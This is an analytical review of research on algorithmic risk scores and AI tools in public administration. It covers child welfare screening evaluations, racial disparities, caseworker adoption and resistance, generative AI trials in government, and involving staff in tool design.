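*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny received a score alongside the usual case records. Children with the highest predicted risk became more likely to receive services or enter foster care, and little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

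Removal is a drastic step for a child, so more foster care is not good in itself. Extra removals can also distort the records that developers use. If a high score makes removal more likely, the score will look more accurate, and a new model trained on those removals will partly reflect the old model's influence.

The fall in later reports is more encouraging, but reports are an imperfect measure of safety. In Colorado, injuries fell while the number of new reports did not clearly change. Allegheny County's first model predicted new reports as well as removals. Its developers later stopped predicting new reports because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect, according to the county's 2024 research summary, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*.

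High scores also changed decisions in Allegheny County, where an investigation is the default for most of the highest-scoring reports. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) analysed 79,725 reports from before and after the tool's launch in August 2016, excluding those that state law required the county to investigate. Investigations increased mainly among the highest-scoring reports.

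Staff also missed fewer serious cases. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a case as missed if staff screened out the report and a child was removed from home within six months. Misses fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of reports about White children and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent of reports about Black children. The improvement came from high-risk reports, where the default applies. However, more high-risk investigations ended without a removal, although some of those families may still have received useful help.

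These are comparisons over time, so another change in the county could have contributed. An independent evaluation had the same problem. *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) reports that the evaluators used interrupted time series, which checks whether an existing trend shifts when a tool is introduced, and acknowledges that this method is less robust than a randomised trial. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that the evaluation suggested more accurate decisions, especially for White children, but had limited power to detect effects.

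### When the displayed score was wrong

In Allegheny County, a technical fault caused the risk-scoring tool to display some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* used the fault to study how staff responded. Their decisions had moved closer to the scores after the tool's launch, but they were less likely to follow incorrect scores than correct ones.

The Allegheny County study provides stronger evidence of effective control than an override rate does, because researchers could calculate what the tool should have displayed and check whether staff departed from the faulty scores in particular. In Poland, nobody knew which profiles were wrong, so an override might have been a correction or a mistake.

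The test was fairly mild, though. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that the fault affected a small fraction of reports and that the displayed score was usually close to the true one. The scores were also "incorrect" only in the sense that the software had miscalculated the model's prediction. A correctly calculated score can still mislead, for example because the model was trained on biased decisions, and the fault provides no evidence on whether staff would notice that.

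### Racial disparities

Child protection agencies investigate Black families more often than White ones, and critics fear that scores based on past records will preserve or widen the gap. The Allegheny evidence seems contradictory. The title of Cheng and colleagues' 2022 paper, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, presents staff as correcting the tool, but Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the tool reduced disparities in staff decisions.

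The two papers use different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compared actual decisions with a hypothetical system in which the score decided alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions before and after the launch. They found that staff had been 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children, and that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, to about 7.6. Both papers could be right. If the score alone would have produced a gap of 15 points, for example, then staff using the tool had a smaller gap than either the score alone or staff without it.

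Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the hypothetical system matters less, because nobody designed the tool to work without staff. Their own comparison is the relevant one for a county deciding whether to introduce a score. But the hypothetical system matters if a county is considering a stronger default, or if staff are so busy that they approve whatever recommendation appears on the screen.

The reduction was largest among the highest-scoring reports, at 6 points, or about 65 percent of the earlier gap. A default leaves staff less room to treat two similar families differently. However, part of the change seems to have come from investigating more high-risk White families rather than fewer Black families. A Black parent who wants less attention from the agency may not see that as an improvement, although it may protect White children whom staff had been missing.

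The gap in removals also narrowed, by about 1.7 percentage points, or 48 percent. To check whether another policy had caused this, Rittenhouse and colleagues used a control group of reports that the county must always investigate. A policy that reduced racial gaps across the whole agency should have reduced them in those reports too. The estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level.

Another reason for caution is that the overall gap in investigations fell sharply when the tool was introduced but then partly returned, and the reduction lasted only among high-risk reports. The researchers also tried to separate justified differences from unjustified ones by comparing children with the same potential for future maltreatment, using later removal as a sign of maltreatment. If removal decisions are themselves biased, this method will make some unjustified differences look justified. Even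 by this measure, a gap of 6 to 7 points remained.

The Colorado trial made it possible to compare decisions by staff alone, staff with the score, and the score alone in one county. Staff without the score investigated Black children far more often than other children. This gap was smaller when staff had the score, mainly because they investigated fewer low-scoring Black children. Relying on the score alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income families than staff investigated.

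But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups used to calculate this result had as few as 23, so the estimates are very imprecise. Differences in *harm* between disadvantaged children and others also appeared to shrink by half or more, but the reductions were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to an error in how the statistical software handled variable names.

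In Northampton County, Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a 2024 study by Eiermann of 121 US counties that used scores after the decision to investigate. Racial gaps narrowed in those counties, but interventions in poorer families may have increased.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the fact that these counties gave different officials different things:

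| County | Who saw the score | What they saw | What changed for high-scoring children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Colorado county | Screening teams | A score and the chance of removal | No increase in investigations |
| Douglas County | Screening teams | A score and a chart of removal rates | Slightly more investigations |
| Western county | Morning screening teams | A score, a risk label and a colour | Small and uncertain effects |
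| Northampton County | Supervisors | A score alongside case records | More services and foster care |
| Allegheny County | Call screeners and their supervisors | A notice that investigation is the default | More investigations |

The effect of a risk score probably depends a great deal on the official's options. A screening team mainly chooses whether to send an investigator, and the law or an already open case may make that choice for them. Northampton's supervisors could direct more scrutiny towards a child, so a high score could affect their decisions in more ways.

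The way a score is displayed can also affect decisions. In the western county, the dashboard turned from orange to red when predicted risk crossed a threshold. Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports just below the threshold with reports just above it, which had almost the same risk, and found that teams investigated the red ones more often. But the investigation rate did not rise at the other three thresholds, and it unexpectedly fell at the lowest one, so the result at the red threshold may be partly due to chance. Allegheny County's default is a much stronger signal than a colour, because staff need a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

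The two Colorado trials may look different because teams saw the score at different points in the meeting. In Douglas County, teams usually opened it only after making an initial decision, which they seldom reconsidered. In the larger county, teams saw it before they deliberated, so it could influence which questions they asked. However, no trial has randomly varied when teams see the score, and the counties differ in other ways.

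The studies also used different measures, and only the larger Colorado trial followed children through hospital records. Researchers who rely on new reports or removals could miss a fall in injuries, or could mistake a change in the agency's behaviour for a change in children's safety. Effects on rare events were hard to detect in all the studies. A trial with several thousand children includes very few cases of confirmed severe abuse, the harm that agencies most want to prevent.

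### Evaluations by people who built the tools

Several of these evaluations involve developers of risk scores. Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein built Allegheny County's tool under contract and wrote the 2026 study of its racial effects with Katherine Rittenhouse. They disclose that they still work with the county and have interests in a company that sells data analytics consulting. Vaithianathan also co-wrote the western county study and leads a university research centre that builds such scores.

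That centre also developed the tool in the larger Colorado county, and gave Grimon and Mills the scores and the random assignments. A coding error at the centre made a few children's assignments depend on how many siblings they had, and the researchers adjusted for this. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool, but their trial is part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead.

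These connections do not make the findings wrong. Developers often have the access that an evaluation needs, and the western county study reports weak effects and serious data problems, which reflect poorly on the product. But researchers with a stake in a tool make many small choices about samples, outcomes and adjustments, and several of the results here are so close to the threshold of significance that such choices could change whether they are significant. Registering an analysis in advance limits those choices, and hospital records provide an outcome that the developers do not control. Other researchers can apply to Allegheny County for the data behind the study of racial disparities and repeat the analysis.

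The connections also limit how far the results apply. The same group developed the tools in Allegheny County, Douglas County and the larger Colorado county, and it worked closely with agencies that agreed to have their decisions studied. A county that buys a score from another supplier and installs it without training or evaluation cannot assume it will see the same effects.

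## Why officials adopt, ignore or resist a tool

A county that buys a risk score cannot assume that its staff will use it. Officials respond to a new tool in at least four ways, and a manager who only counts how often staff open it will be unable to tell some of these responses apart.

*Willing use* means that officials use a tool because they find it helpful. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) describes a children's services practitioner in the UK whose dashboard flagged children as possibly at risk, often based on outdated records. She used the flags to choose which children to discuss first, and told partner organisations her choices two weeks before the meeting so that they could collect current information.

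Officials who *use a tool as a formality*, also called symbolic compliance, consult it without changing their decisions. In a US county where teams looked at a risk score in weekly meetings, one practitioner told Snow that a low score would never reverse a decision to assign a case for investigation.

*Quiet neglect* means not using a tool, without making an issue of it. Two practitioners in another UK authority had been able to use a tool for about a year. Nobody required them to use it, and neither did. One of them still spoke well of it and compared its advice to an experienced colleague's, so an official can accept a tool without using it.

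*Open resistance* means objecting to the tool or refusing to work with it. Another user of the UK dashboard visited a school to discuss a child it had flagged as high risk and learned there that the child had died. She complained repeatedly about the old data, saw no improvement and eventually ignored the tool.

Some resistance is hidden. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, cite research in which child welfare workers who knew a tool's limits manipulated the information they entered. An agency's records would show these workers agreeing with the tool, just as records showed agreement by the Polish counsellors who chose answers to get the profile they wanted.

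### Thirteen practitioners and three kinds of use

Snow interviewed 13 children's services practitioners for about an hour each. Four used the UK dashboard, which applied fixed rules to data such as school attendance. Four worked in the US county, where a statistical model produced the risk score. The other five worked at two UK sites and were asked about a tool that wrote a two-page brief on a family. None of them was using it, because it was optional at one site and delayed at the other, so their answers were informed guesses about what they would do.

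Snow asked practitioners how they used the tools and had them talk through three invented cases. Nine combined the tool's output with their own judgement, five ignored the tool and one deferred to it. These counts total 15 for 13 people because two people fitted two categories.

Snow calls combining the two "artificing", after "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on a good-enough decision when time and information are short. Artificing is satisficing with an algorithm supplying some of the information.

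These counts probably make practice look better than it was. Snow counted people as combining the tool with their own judgment if they said they were willing to reconsider a decision because of it, which is easy to say in an interview. Few would admit to deferring to the tool, because at least one agency had told its staff not to base decisions solely on it. The one person who deferred first said that the dashboard's flags would not guide her. But when asked to imagine that a child she knew and had no worries about had five flags, she said she would investigate at once. Snow points out that she may have been cautious about a child's safety rather than confident in the software. Closing a worrying case because of a low score would have been a clearer sign of deference, but nobody described doing that.

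Seven of the nine practitioners who combined the tool with their own judgement also showed signs of bias. In one invented case, the tool rated a boy as low risk, but an almost identical case had gone badly wrong the week before. Several practitioners said they would be more careful as a result. Snow treats this as a bias towards vivid recent events, though the tool's failure in an almost identical case is also some reason to doubt its rating.

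Snow calls ignoring a tool "algorithm aversion", a term that fits some of these practitioners better than others. One seemed to trust people more than software. If a colleague was worried about a child's attendance, she would phone the school even if the tool showed 100 percent. Others ignored a tool because they thought their own assessment was complete, and they might have ignored a colleague too.

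Five conditions separated the practitioners who combined from those who ignored:

| Condition | Combined the tool with their judgement | Ignored the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the tool | Could name many data sources and what the tool predicted | Knew little about the data or how the tool worked |
| View of human judgement | Saw its limits, such as dismissing a report because the family was familiar | Thought it superior, especially face to face |
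| Value of the tool | Expected to work faster or miss less | Saw nothing that it would add |
| Chance to change the tool | Had given feedback or joined a pilot | Felt that their feedback went nowhere |
| Match with expectations | Usually agreed with its output | Had seen scores that made no sense to them |

Snow does not consider agreement with people's existing views a good reason to use a tool, because a tool that only confirms what they think cannot correct them. The Dutch police officers also put more trust in advice that fitted their judgement.

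The interviews cannot show that these conditions caused the different kinds of use. Someone who has decided to ignore a score has no reason to learn where it comes from, so poor understanding could result from ignoring the score. Training alone does not explain the differences, since people with the same training on the same tool understood it very differently. Age, seniority and years of experience did not predict how people used the tools, but with 13 people only a very large difference would have shown up.

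### Who carries the risk and the extra work

Snow's conditions mostly concern what a person thinks of the tool. Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, also asked what using it might cost that person. They and their colleagues interviewed 16 people in the United States from journalism, law, medicine, and public health and welfare. They studied adoption, by which they mean voluntary and consistent use, and found four factors behind it:

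- the person's professional experience and personal biases
- beliefs about what the AI can do and how far to trust it
- consequences for the person, such as legal liability, damage to reputation and extra work
- expected effects on others, such as the employer and the people whose cases are decided

In both studies, people who trust their own experience more than a model see less reason to consult one. People's beliefs about a tool also affect whether they use it, even when those beliefs are wrong. Some of Snow's practitioners rejected tools because they thought software could not take account of written observations, although both AI tools used case notes. Yu and Talwalkar describe the opposite mistake, in which people adopt a model because they wrongly assume it is neutral.

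Yu and Talwalkar do not include the chance to change a tool among their factors. The closest finding from their interviews is that several people preferred chatbots to tools that give a single recommendation, because they could ask a chatbot questions.

Concerns about liability made some interviewees wary of AI. Doctors asked who would be responsible if a model was wrong, and one interviewee said that judges might fear political damage from relying on one. This seems to conflict with the Polish job centres, where fear of repercussions discouraged counsellors from rejecting the software's result. The difference may be that officials might have to justify using a tool when it is optional, but departing from it when it is compulsory. The same fear of blame could then lead officials to ignore a tool in one agency and follow it in another.

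Workload can also discourage or encourage adoption. Poor integration with existing systems put people off, while one public health interviewee said that understaffed services might adopt AI to avoid burnout. Only four of the 16 interviewees worked in public health and welfare, and two of those were mainly researchers, so the study is better evidence about professionals in general than about caseworkers.

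### What Danish caseworkers wanted from a tool

Officials may also want a tool for reasons that its developers did not have in mind. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, held a workshop in 2019 with 35 to 40 Danish caseworkers, of whom nine or ten had worked in job centres. The group discussed an invented jobseeker, aged 40, with arthritis and early signs of depression. They then voted on what part an algorithm could play in four decisions:

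| Decision | Algorithm may decide | Algorithm may advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether to begin with a gentle internship | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Whether to move to a less demanding internship on health grounds | 1 | 13 | 7 |

Most caseworkers wanted advice from the software, largely because it would help them persuade other people. Job centres pay doctors for medical documentation and managers have to approve the cost, so a software recommendation could strengthen a caseworker's request. Caseworkers could also tell a reluctant jobseeker that most people in the same situation had benefited from an internship.

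A caseworker who has already made a decision and wants backing for it has little use for advice that contradicts it. One participant wanted a prompt when a jobseeker had failed to complete any of the last nine internships, but did not want the system to archive the prompt. Without a record, the caseworker could use the advice when it helped and ignore it at other times without being asked why later. A manager might prefer to keep the record, and could use the same software to refuse a request for medical documentation.

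When Flügge and colleagues interviewed job centre staff and watched them at work, they found reasons to doubt the votes. Nine people had been willing to automate requests for medical records, which had seemed the simplest of the four decisions. But a jobseeker may take the request as a sign of distrust, so a caseworker may wait until they know each other better. The diagnosis may not be finished if the jobseeker is leaving a psychiatric hospital, and the records may not matter if they lost their job after quarrelling with the boss.

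Denmark's employment agency introduced an algorithm that predicted which newly unemployed people were at risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers struggled to understand the prediction, and its value was unclear to them and to the unemployed people they met. They wanted to know what to do next, for instance whether a tired jobseeker should try another two weeks of an internship. One caseworker registered a woman as on sick leave so that she could concentrate on treatment for cannabis use, although under the rules this did not exempt her from looking for work. The caseworker could not have judged from the woman's risk of long-term unemployment whether this was wise.

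Some caseworkers also feared losing their skills. One compared relying on a tool to walking around Copenhagen with a GPS and never learning the way. Another thought advice from software might replace the advice colleagues give each other. Making the tool more accurate would not address the fear of losing skills, because staff would probably rely on it more and practise less without it.

### Acceptance before the tool arrives

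In France, work on making statistical profiling acceptable began before employment advisers had the tool, and statisticians had been discussing such profiling for years. For a debate in January 2007, the French statistical society (SFdS, 2007) compared three ways of judging a jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment: an adviser's interview assessment, membership of a group known to be at risk, and a score from a mathematical model.

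Delpierre, Demazière and El Fatihi (2023), in *The stealth legitimization of a controversial policy tool*, used interviews and written sources to trace how profiling became acceptable inside the French employment service. They found that the profiling tool changed, for both technical and political reasons, while broader reforms changed the service and how it managed its staff. They argue that this gradual rationalisation is powerful, and perhaps irreversible, because it changes the advisers before anyone deploys the tool.

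Advisers who have spent years sorting jobseekers into categories may find a score unremarkable. If so, a survey taken just before and just after a tool's launch would miss much of what led them to accept it. However, the French study covers what happened before advisers encountered the tool, so it does not show how they later used it.

### Chat assistants that officials choose themselves

An agency usually chooses a risk score and gives it to its staff, but officials often start using generative AI without waiting for their agency. *Perception des agents publics sur l'arrivée de l'IA au travail* (2026), a French government survey by the Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique, covered 1,867 officials who had already encountered AI tools. Of these, 55 percent used chat assistants on their own initiative and 85 percent used tools from their employer, but only 31 percent had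 received training from their employer.

About 83 percent of survey respondents felt positive about the arrival of AI in their work, and 80 percent wanted the state to use it more widely. But the survey left out officials with no exposure to AI, and 84 percent of respondents belonged to the two most senior staff categories, so it offers little evidence about the views of counter clerks. Among people who had used AI for less than six months, 43 percent said it had reduced tedious tasks, and the share was higher among longer-term users. Longer-term users may have learned to use it better, or people who found it useless may have stopped using it.

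The UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) gave 20,000 employees an assistant built into their office software. IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day and that 82 percent would not want to go back to working without it.

One participating department looked more closely at whether the time savings were real. The Department for Business and Trade, in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), asked staff to keep a diary of each task and calculated:

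time saved = estimated time without Copilot − time taken with Copilot

The department counted all the time spent on a task as lost if the official discarded the output or did the task only because they had Copilot. For example, if a summary took 10 minutes with Copilot and would have taken 25 without it, the department would count 15 minutes saved if the official used the summary, but 10 minutes lost if they discarded it.

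By this measure, Copilot saved a little time on most kinds of task, but scheduling and making images took longer. The department found no evidence that the savings improved productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. Yet 72 percent of respondents were satisfied. About 70 percent of the licences had gone to volunteers and only 32 percent of participants returned a usable diary, so even these results may be too favourable to the tool. Satisfaction seems to be a poor guide to how much a tool helps an agency, though users may reasonably value an easier day for its own sake.

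### Checking text instead of a score

A chat assistant that summarises a family's file comes much closer to being a decision-support algorithm than one that polishes an email, because an official may base a decision on the summary. Checking a summary also differs from checking a score, which is one number. A summary may contain dozens of claims, any of which can be false, and may leave out a fact that no reader would know to look for.

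Small error rates add up. If a summary makes 40 statements and each independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 percent. About one summary in three would contain a mistake. To find it, the official would have to compare every statement with the source, which would use up much of the time the tool had saved. In the Copilot trial, participants checked outputs inconsistently, and some reported invented content.

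According to the charity CARE (2026), 85 UK local authorities use AI tools to transcribe and summarise social workers' conversations, and some official records have contained false warnings of suicidal thoughts. These findings come from research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, which interviewed 39 social workers at 17 councils. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that many of them saved time, but that they disagreed widely about how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for checking.

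A social worker who was in the room can check the text against memory, but a colleague who opens the file a year later cannot, and may treat a false warning as something a person observed. Social workers could also face professional or legal consequences for such errors, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. This liability may make some of them more reluctant to use tools they now like.

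### What a language model missed in case notes

Moon and colleagues tested a more ambitious use with a large Canadian child welfare agency. The agency worried that some families stayed in its care system for too long, and wanted to track their progress. Each family's plan lists activities, such as working with a mediator on custody. The researchers gave a language model one case note and one activity at a time. The model summarised the note, then answered yes or no to whether the summary showed work towards the activity. One researcher read all 6,031 notes from 100 cases, and asked colleagues at the agency about the ambiguous ones.

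The model agreed with the human reader on 80 percent of notes in the shortest cases and 73 percent in the longest. Two readers who guessed would often agree too, so Moon and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 for the shortest cases, 0.40 for long ones and 0.47 for the longest.

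The model missed 13 to 15 percent of relevant notes, whatever the length of the case. For example, it did not connect the plan's activity on mental health treatment with a note about a person's voluntary hospital stay, which gave the hospital's name as an acronym and mentioned a "Form 1". It more often made the opposite mistake, marking 27 to 47 percent of irrelevant notes as relevant. If a plan mentioned a safety plan, for example, the model tended to mark any remark about safety as relevant.

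The researchers used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model that could run on local machines so that the notes stayed confidential. It is far weaker than the best models of 2026, which would probably recognise more of the jargon. Removing names also made it harder to tell which parent a note was about.

A better model would not settle every disagreement, because the people involved also disagreed with each other. In one case, a caseworker reluctantly mediated between separated parents, although the plan was to find them a mediator. Managers might not count this as progress, since it was outside the caseworker's job, but caseworkers often do this kind of thing to build a relationship with a family. In the longest cases, new problems such as a parent's house arrest could also make the plan out of date.

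The Canadian model did best in short, simple cases, where caseworkers need the least help. In the Colorado trial of risk scores, by contrast, almost all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases. Staff who tried a tool like the Canadian one might reasonably use it to find old notes but ignore it when deciding what a family needs.

### Understanding, acceptance and poor tools

Snow's interviews suggest that officials who understand a tool are more willing to use it. This makes sense when they have underestimated it, like the practitioners who did not know that the software took account of case notes. But an official who believes that a model is neutral may have good reason to accept it less readily after learning how past decisions shaped its data. Explaining a tool should therefore raise acceptance of some tools and lower acceptance of others. An agency that judges its training by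 how much staff like the tool afterwards will mistake justified doubts for a failure of the training.

Understanding a tool does not by itself determine whether officials accept it. Both users of the UK dashboard knew that its data were old. One ignored the dashboard after her complaints changed nothing, while the other, whom the authority had invited to help improve the data, found a way to work with the dashboard.

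When officials ignore a good tool, they waste it and make it look less effective than it is. Suppose a tool improves decisions by 10 percentage points when officials use it, but 40 percent of them ignore it. An evaluation that compares whole offices will find an improvement of only 6 points. Snow criticises an evaluation of Allegheny County's tool for overlooking this possibility.

Ignoring a tool in this way protects people when the tool is poor. The Swiss caseworkers who largely disregarded predictions of unemployment were right to, because their own estimates were better. Accepting a tool does less harm when officials use its output as a reason to find out more, as the practitioner with the two-week notice did, than when they copy it into a file unchecked.

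Open resistance to a poor tool is more useful to managers than quiet neglect. The practitioner who complained about the dashboard told her authority about a specific fault it could fix. When two others never opened their tool, their authority could not tell from this whether the tool was bad, badly explained or just one more thing to read.

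## Involving end-users in design and testing

Snow's interviews suggest that officials use a tool more willingly if they have had a chance to change it. An agency could therefore involve its staff, but involvement can range from helping to decide what a tool is for to filling in a survey once it is installed. Consulting officials gives them influence only if different answers from them would have led the agency to build a different tool.

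### What officials can change at each stage

The earlier officials join, the more is still open:

| Stage | What officials can change | What is usually settled by then |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Whether to build a tool, and for which decision | Very little |
| Selecting data | Which records count, how to label old cases, which errors matter most | The purpose |
| Translating rules and practice into code | How the software treats an unclear rule, and where it leaves room for judgement | The purpose and the data |
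| Piloting | Screens, log-ins, working routines, and possibly whether to launch | Most of the design |
| Evaluation after launch | Corrections and additions, and possibly withdrawal | Almost everything |

Some seemingly technical choices at the data stage are policy choices. A benefit-fraud model can wrongly flag honest people or miss dishonest ones, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, point out that a false accusation may be the worse error in fraud detection, whereas missing someone may be worse when a tool looks for people in need. A caseworker who meets these people can judge the consequences better than a programmer can.

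Work practices that vary are hard to translate into code. Sosnowski (2025), in *Using ICT to Patch the Shortcomings of New Public Management*, studied software that helps Polish municipalities grant and organise care for elderly and disabled people. The municipalities provide care in different ways, and Sosnowski argues that the software has to reflect this. A developer who talked to staff in only one municipality could easily build its practices into the software that all of them use.

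A pilot gives officials influence only if the agency is prepared to change or abandon the tool afterwards. Otherwise it is closer to training.

### Developers make most of the choices

Dankloff and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had worked on algorithms for the Dutch public sector, 10 of them in social security. Each interview lasted about an hour. The researchers labelled every mention of a role, task or project stage, then counted how often these occurred together.

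Interviewees mentioned developers 189 times, end-users 107 times, policymakers 92 times and the people whose data the systems used 22 times. Developers came up most often when interviewees discussed formulating the goal, building the model and evaluating it. One developer said that the team had defined the measures of success with the municipality, but that two team members made the final selection.

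The counts are a rough guide to who took part, because the researchers counted even a complaint that end-users were missing from development as a mention of end-users in development. Dankloff and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and the figure of 107 probably makes end-users look more involved than they were. The quotations are better evidence. One developer said that the municipality was "too loosely involved in the project" and that it was hard to get a clear answer about how staff would use the results. The developers seem to have wanted more input than they got, so we shouldn't assume that they shut officials out.

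Part of the explanation may be that officials do not think of this work as theirs. In *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, a dissertation from Delft University of Technology, Nouws (2026) argues that public servants underestimate their influence on these systems as long as they do not see themselves as designers. Nouws treats an algorithmic system as a combination of software, people and rules. On this view, a manager who decides which staff must check a score is designing part of the system, even if they have never seen its code.

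Nouws found that Dutch public bodies tend to divide the work among three groups. The department that wants the tool acts as the client, the IT department or an outside company acts as the supplier, and privacy officers, lawyers and others check that the result complies with the rules. The client formally makes the decisions but often does not know what is technically possible, so developers reformulate the question to suit what they can build. The head of one data science team said, "we have to educate our client". Those who check compliance often join too late to change much.

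Differences in pace make this worse, because developers often deliver a new version every few weeks, while lawyers and policy specialists work to slower timetables and find it hard to keep up. People also leave before projects finish. One interviewee described how a department head left after agreeing on access to data, and the project waited another month for a successor to arrive and settle in.

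The client in this arrangement is often a policymaker, so a caseworker may be one step further from the developers. Research on the subject has a similar gap, since none of the 11 people Dankloff and colleagues interviewed was an end-user. The earlier *Dismantling Digital Cages* (Nouws, Janssen and Dobbe, 2022) drew on ten meetings of a group of Dutch public bodies and on interviews with a lead developer and three policymakers. Caseworkers might have described their own role differently, for instance if they had given informal advice that a manager never heard about.

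### Norway: writing benefit rules as code

Norway's labour and welfare administration, NAV, pays a benefit to people who lose income while caring for a sick child. Applications rose sharply when schools and kindergartens closed during the pandemic, and NAV decided to automate much of the processing. Geirbo and Røste (2023), in *Talking About Algorithms*, interviewed five people who took part in the project, including developers, product managers and caseworkers, and read NAV's strategy documents and earlier project reports.

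The system applies fixed rules and does not learn from old cases. It collects information from public registers and checks the legal requirements one at a time, such as whether the applicant met the deadline, has lived in Norway long enough and has provided information from a doctor. It then calculates the payment. Caseworkers review the results and step in at set points.

NAV released some caseworkers from their ordinary duties to join the project team. Other caseworkers could post questions and problems on a digital platform, and those on the team helped developers, designers and lawyers understand these posts. Developers used the caseworkers' own terms and drew decision trees to show where the system would reject an application.

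Writing the rules as code exposed gaps in the law. One developer asked how to calculate a 20 percent loss of income for someone who had never had a job, a group that the previous system had not categorised. Elsewhere, two provisions cancelled each other out. A programmer has to fill such a gap for the software to run, and that choice applies to every similar applicant, whereas a caseworker's decision on paper settles only one case. Geirbo and Røste warn that programmers can make such decisions without realising it and without leaving a record. Someone is more likely to notice these decisions if caseworkers and lawyers work alongside the programmers.

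Caseworkers also influenced the system after launch. At first they could not correct the mistakes that applicants often made in their applications. NAV then added a tool called Punch, which lets caseworkers override what the system has received with the right information.

Even so, the system upset some staff. Many caseworkers were used to reading a whole application before deciding, but the system gave them separate small tasks in a fixed order. A developer said that some felt they no longer owned their cases. A caseworker said that experienced colleagues whom everybody used to ask for help now had to ask younger ones. Others took automation as a sign that NAV did not trust their work.

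The caseworkers on the team could influence how the system applied the rules, but NAV had already decided to automate. Improving the code could not satisfy colleagues who objected to having the work divided up. The interviews do not show how common such objections were, because all five informants had worked on the project and were partly describing how other people felt.

NAV also had to decide when to involve ordinary users. Developers who release a new part of the system late lose the chance to learn from its users, but if they release it early, staff see more errors and trust it less. One developer said that lost trust takes a long time to return. Early involvement can therefore reduce acceptance for a while, even if it improves the system.

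### Lower Saxony: a tool that patrol officers did not use

The state criminal police office in Lower Saxony, Germany, developed its own burglary prediction software, PreMAP, partly because it wanted to understand how the software made its predictions. After a burglary, PreMAP scores the chance of another one within 400 metres over the next 72 hours. If the score passes a threshold, a red area appears on a map, and specially trained officers can use local knowledge to add or remove areas. Patrols were meant to spend more time in the red areas.

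Police departments began testing PreMAP in 2016. A review reported that PreMAP's simple design ensured "a high level of acceptance of the tool among police officers".

The office later joined an EU-funded project led by design researchers at the University of Salford, originally to make the software more effective. *Better technological security solutions through human-centred design and development* (Wootton, Davey and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers from the police office shadowed and observed officers for six months, then held interviews and focus groups. They found that frontline officers were not using PreMAP. Nobody was charging the tablets supplied for it, and police stations were not showing the predictions on their wall screens. Officers found logging in slow and complicated, and they doubted they could learn much from the data about areas they already knew well.

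The earlier review and the later observations could both be accurate. Officers may have liked a simple map when someone showed it to them but had no reason to open it during a shift. Their enthusiasm may also have faded after the pilot. In either case, an agency that relied on the pilot's results would have believed that its officers had accepted the tool when they were not using it.

The project team had begun by asking how to improve the system and get officers to follow its predictions. The findings led it to ask instead what information patrol officers needed. Officers needed more than burglary forecasts, because they were also missing news from earlier shifts, and what they heard depended on the habits of individual managers and analysts.

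Four teams with different professional backgrounds developed ideas at a workshop, and the police office then chose one to build and test with users. The result, called PATROL, is mostly a way of working. It consists of a guide for analysts, a standard daily briefing, a guide for the managers who give it, and a channel on the police's existing messaging service where officers can share information. PreMAP's predictions became one item in the briefing.

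Of the cases here, this is the clearest example of users changing the problem to be solved. They did so mainly by being observed, without having to be asked to design software. But Wootton and colleagues led the project they describe, and they were still exploring ways to evaluate PATROL when they wrote. Their account shows why officers had ignored the old tool, but not whether officers use the new briefings or whether burglaries fell.

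The redesign also did not settle whether the predictions were worth having. Wootton and colleagues mention that Kent Police in England paid £100,000 a year for a similar product and ended the contract after five years. The product had predicted well where crime would happen, but there was no evidence that the force used the predictions to reduce it. An evaluation in another German state, Baden-Württemberg, could not separate the effect of the state's software from other influences on burglary.

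### Four routes from involvement to acceptance

Both cases make it plausible that involvement can raise acceptance, but it could do so in several ways. These lead to different expectations about the officials who were left out:

| Route | How it works | Who should accept the tool more |
|---|---|---|
| Better fit | Officials' advice makes the tool more useful | Everyone who uses it |
| More knowledge | Participants learn what the tool can do | Participants, if what they learn is reassuring |
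| Ownership | People value what they helped to make | Participants |
| Selection | People who like new tools volunteer | Nobody, because the volunteers were already willing |

Involving users may increase acceptance by making the tool more useful, or only by making participants feel attached to their own project. The difference matters to an agency because a more useful tool also benefits staff who took no part in the design, while attachment may satisfy the few officials who participated and leave the many others indifferent.

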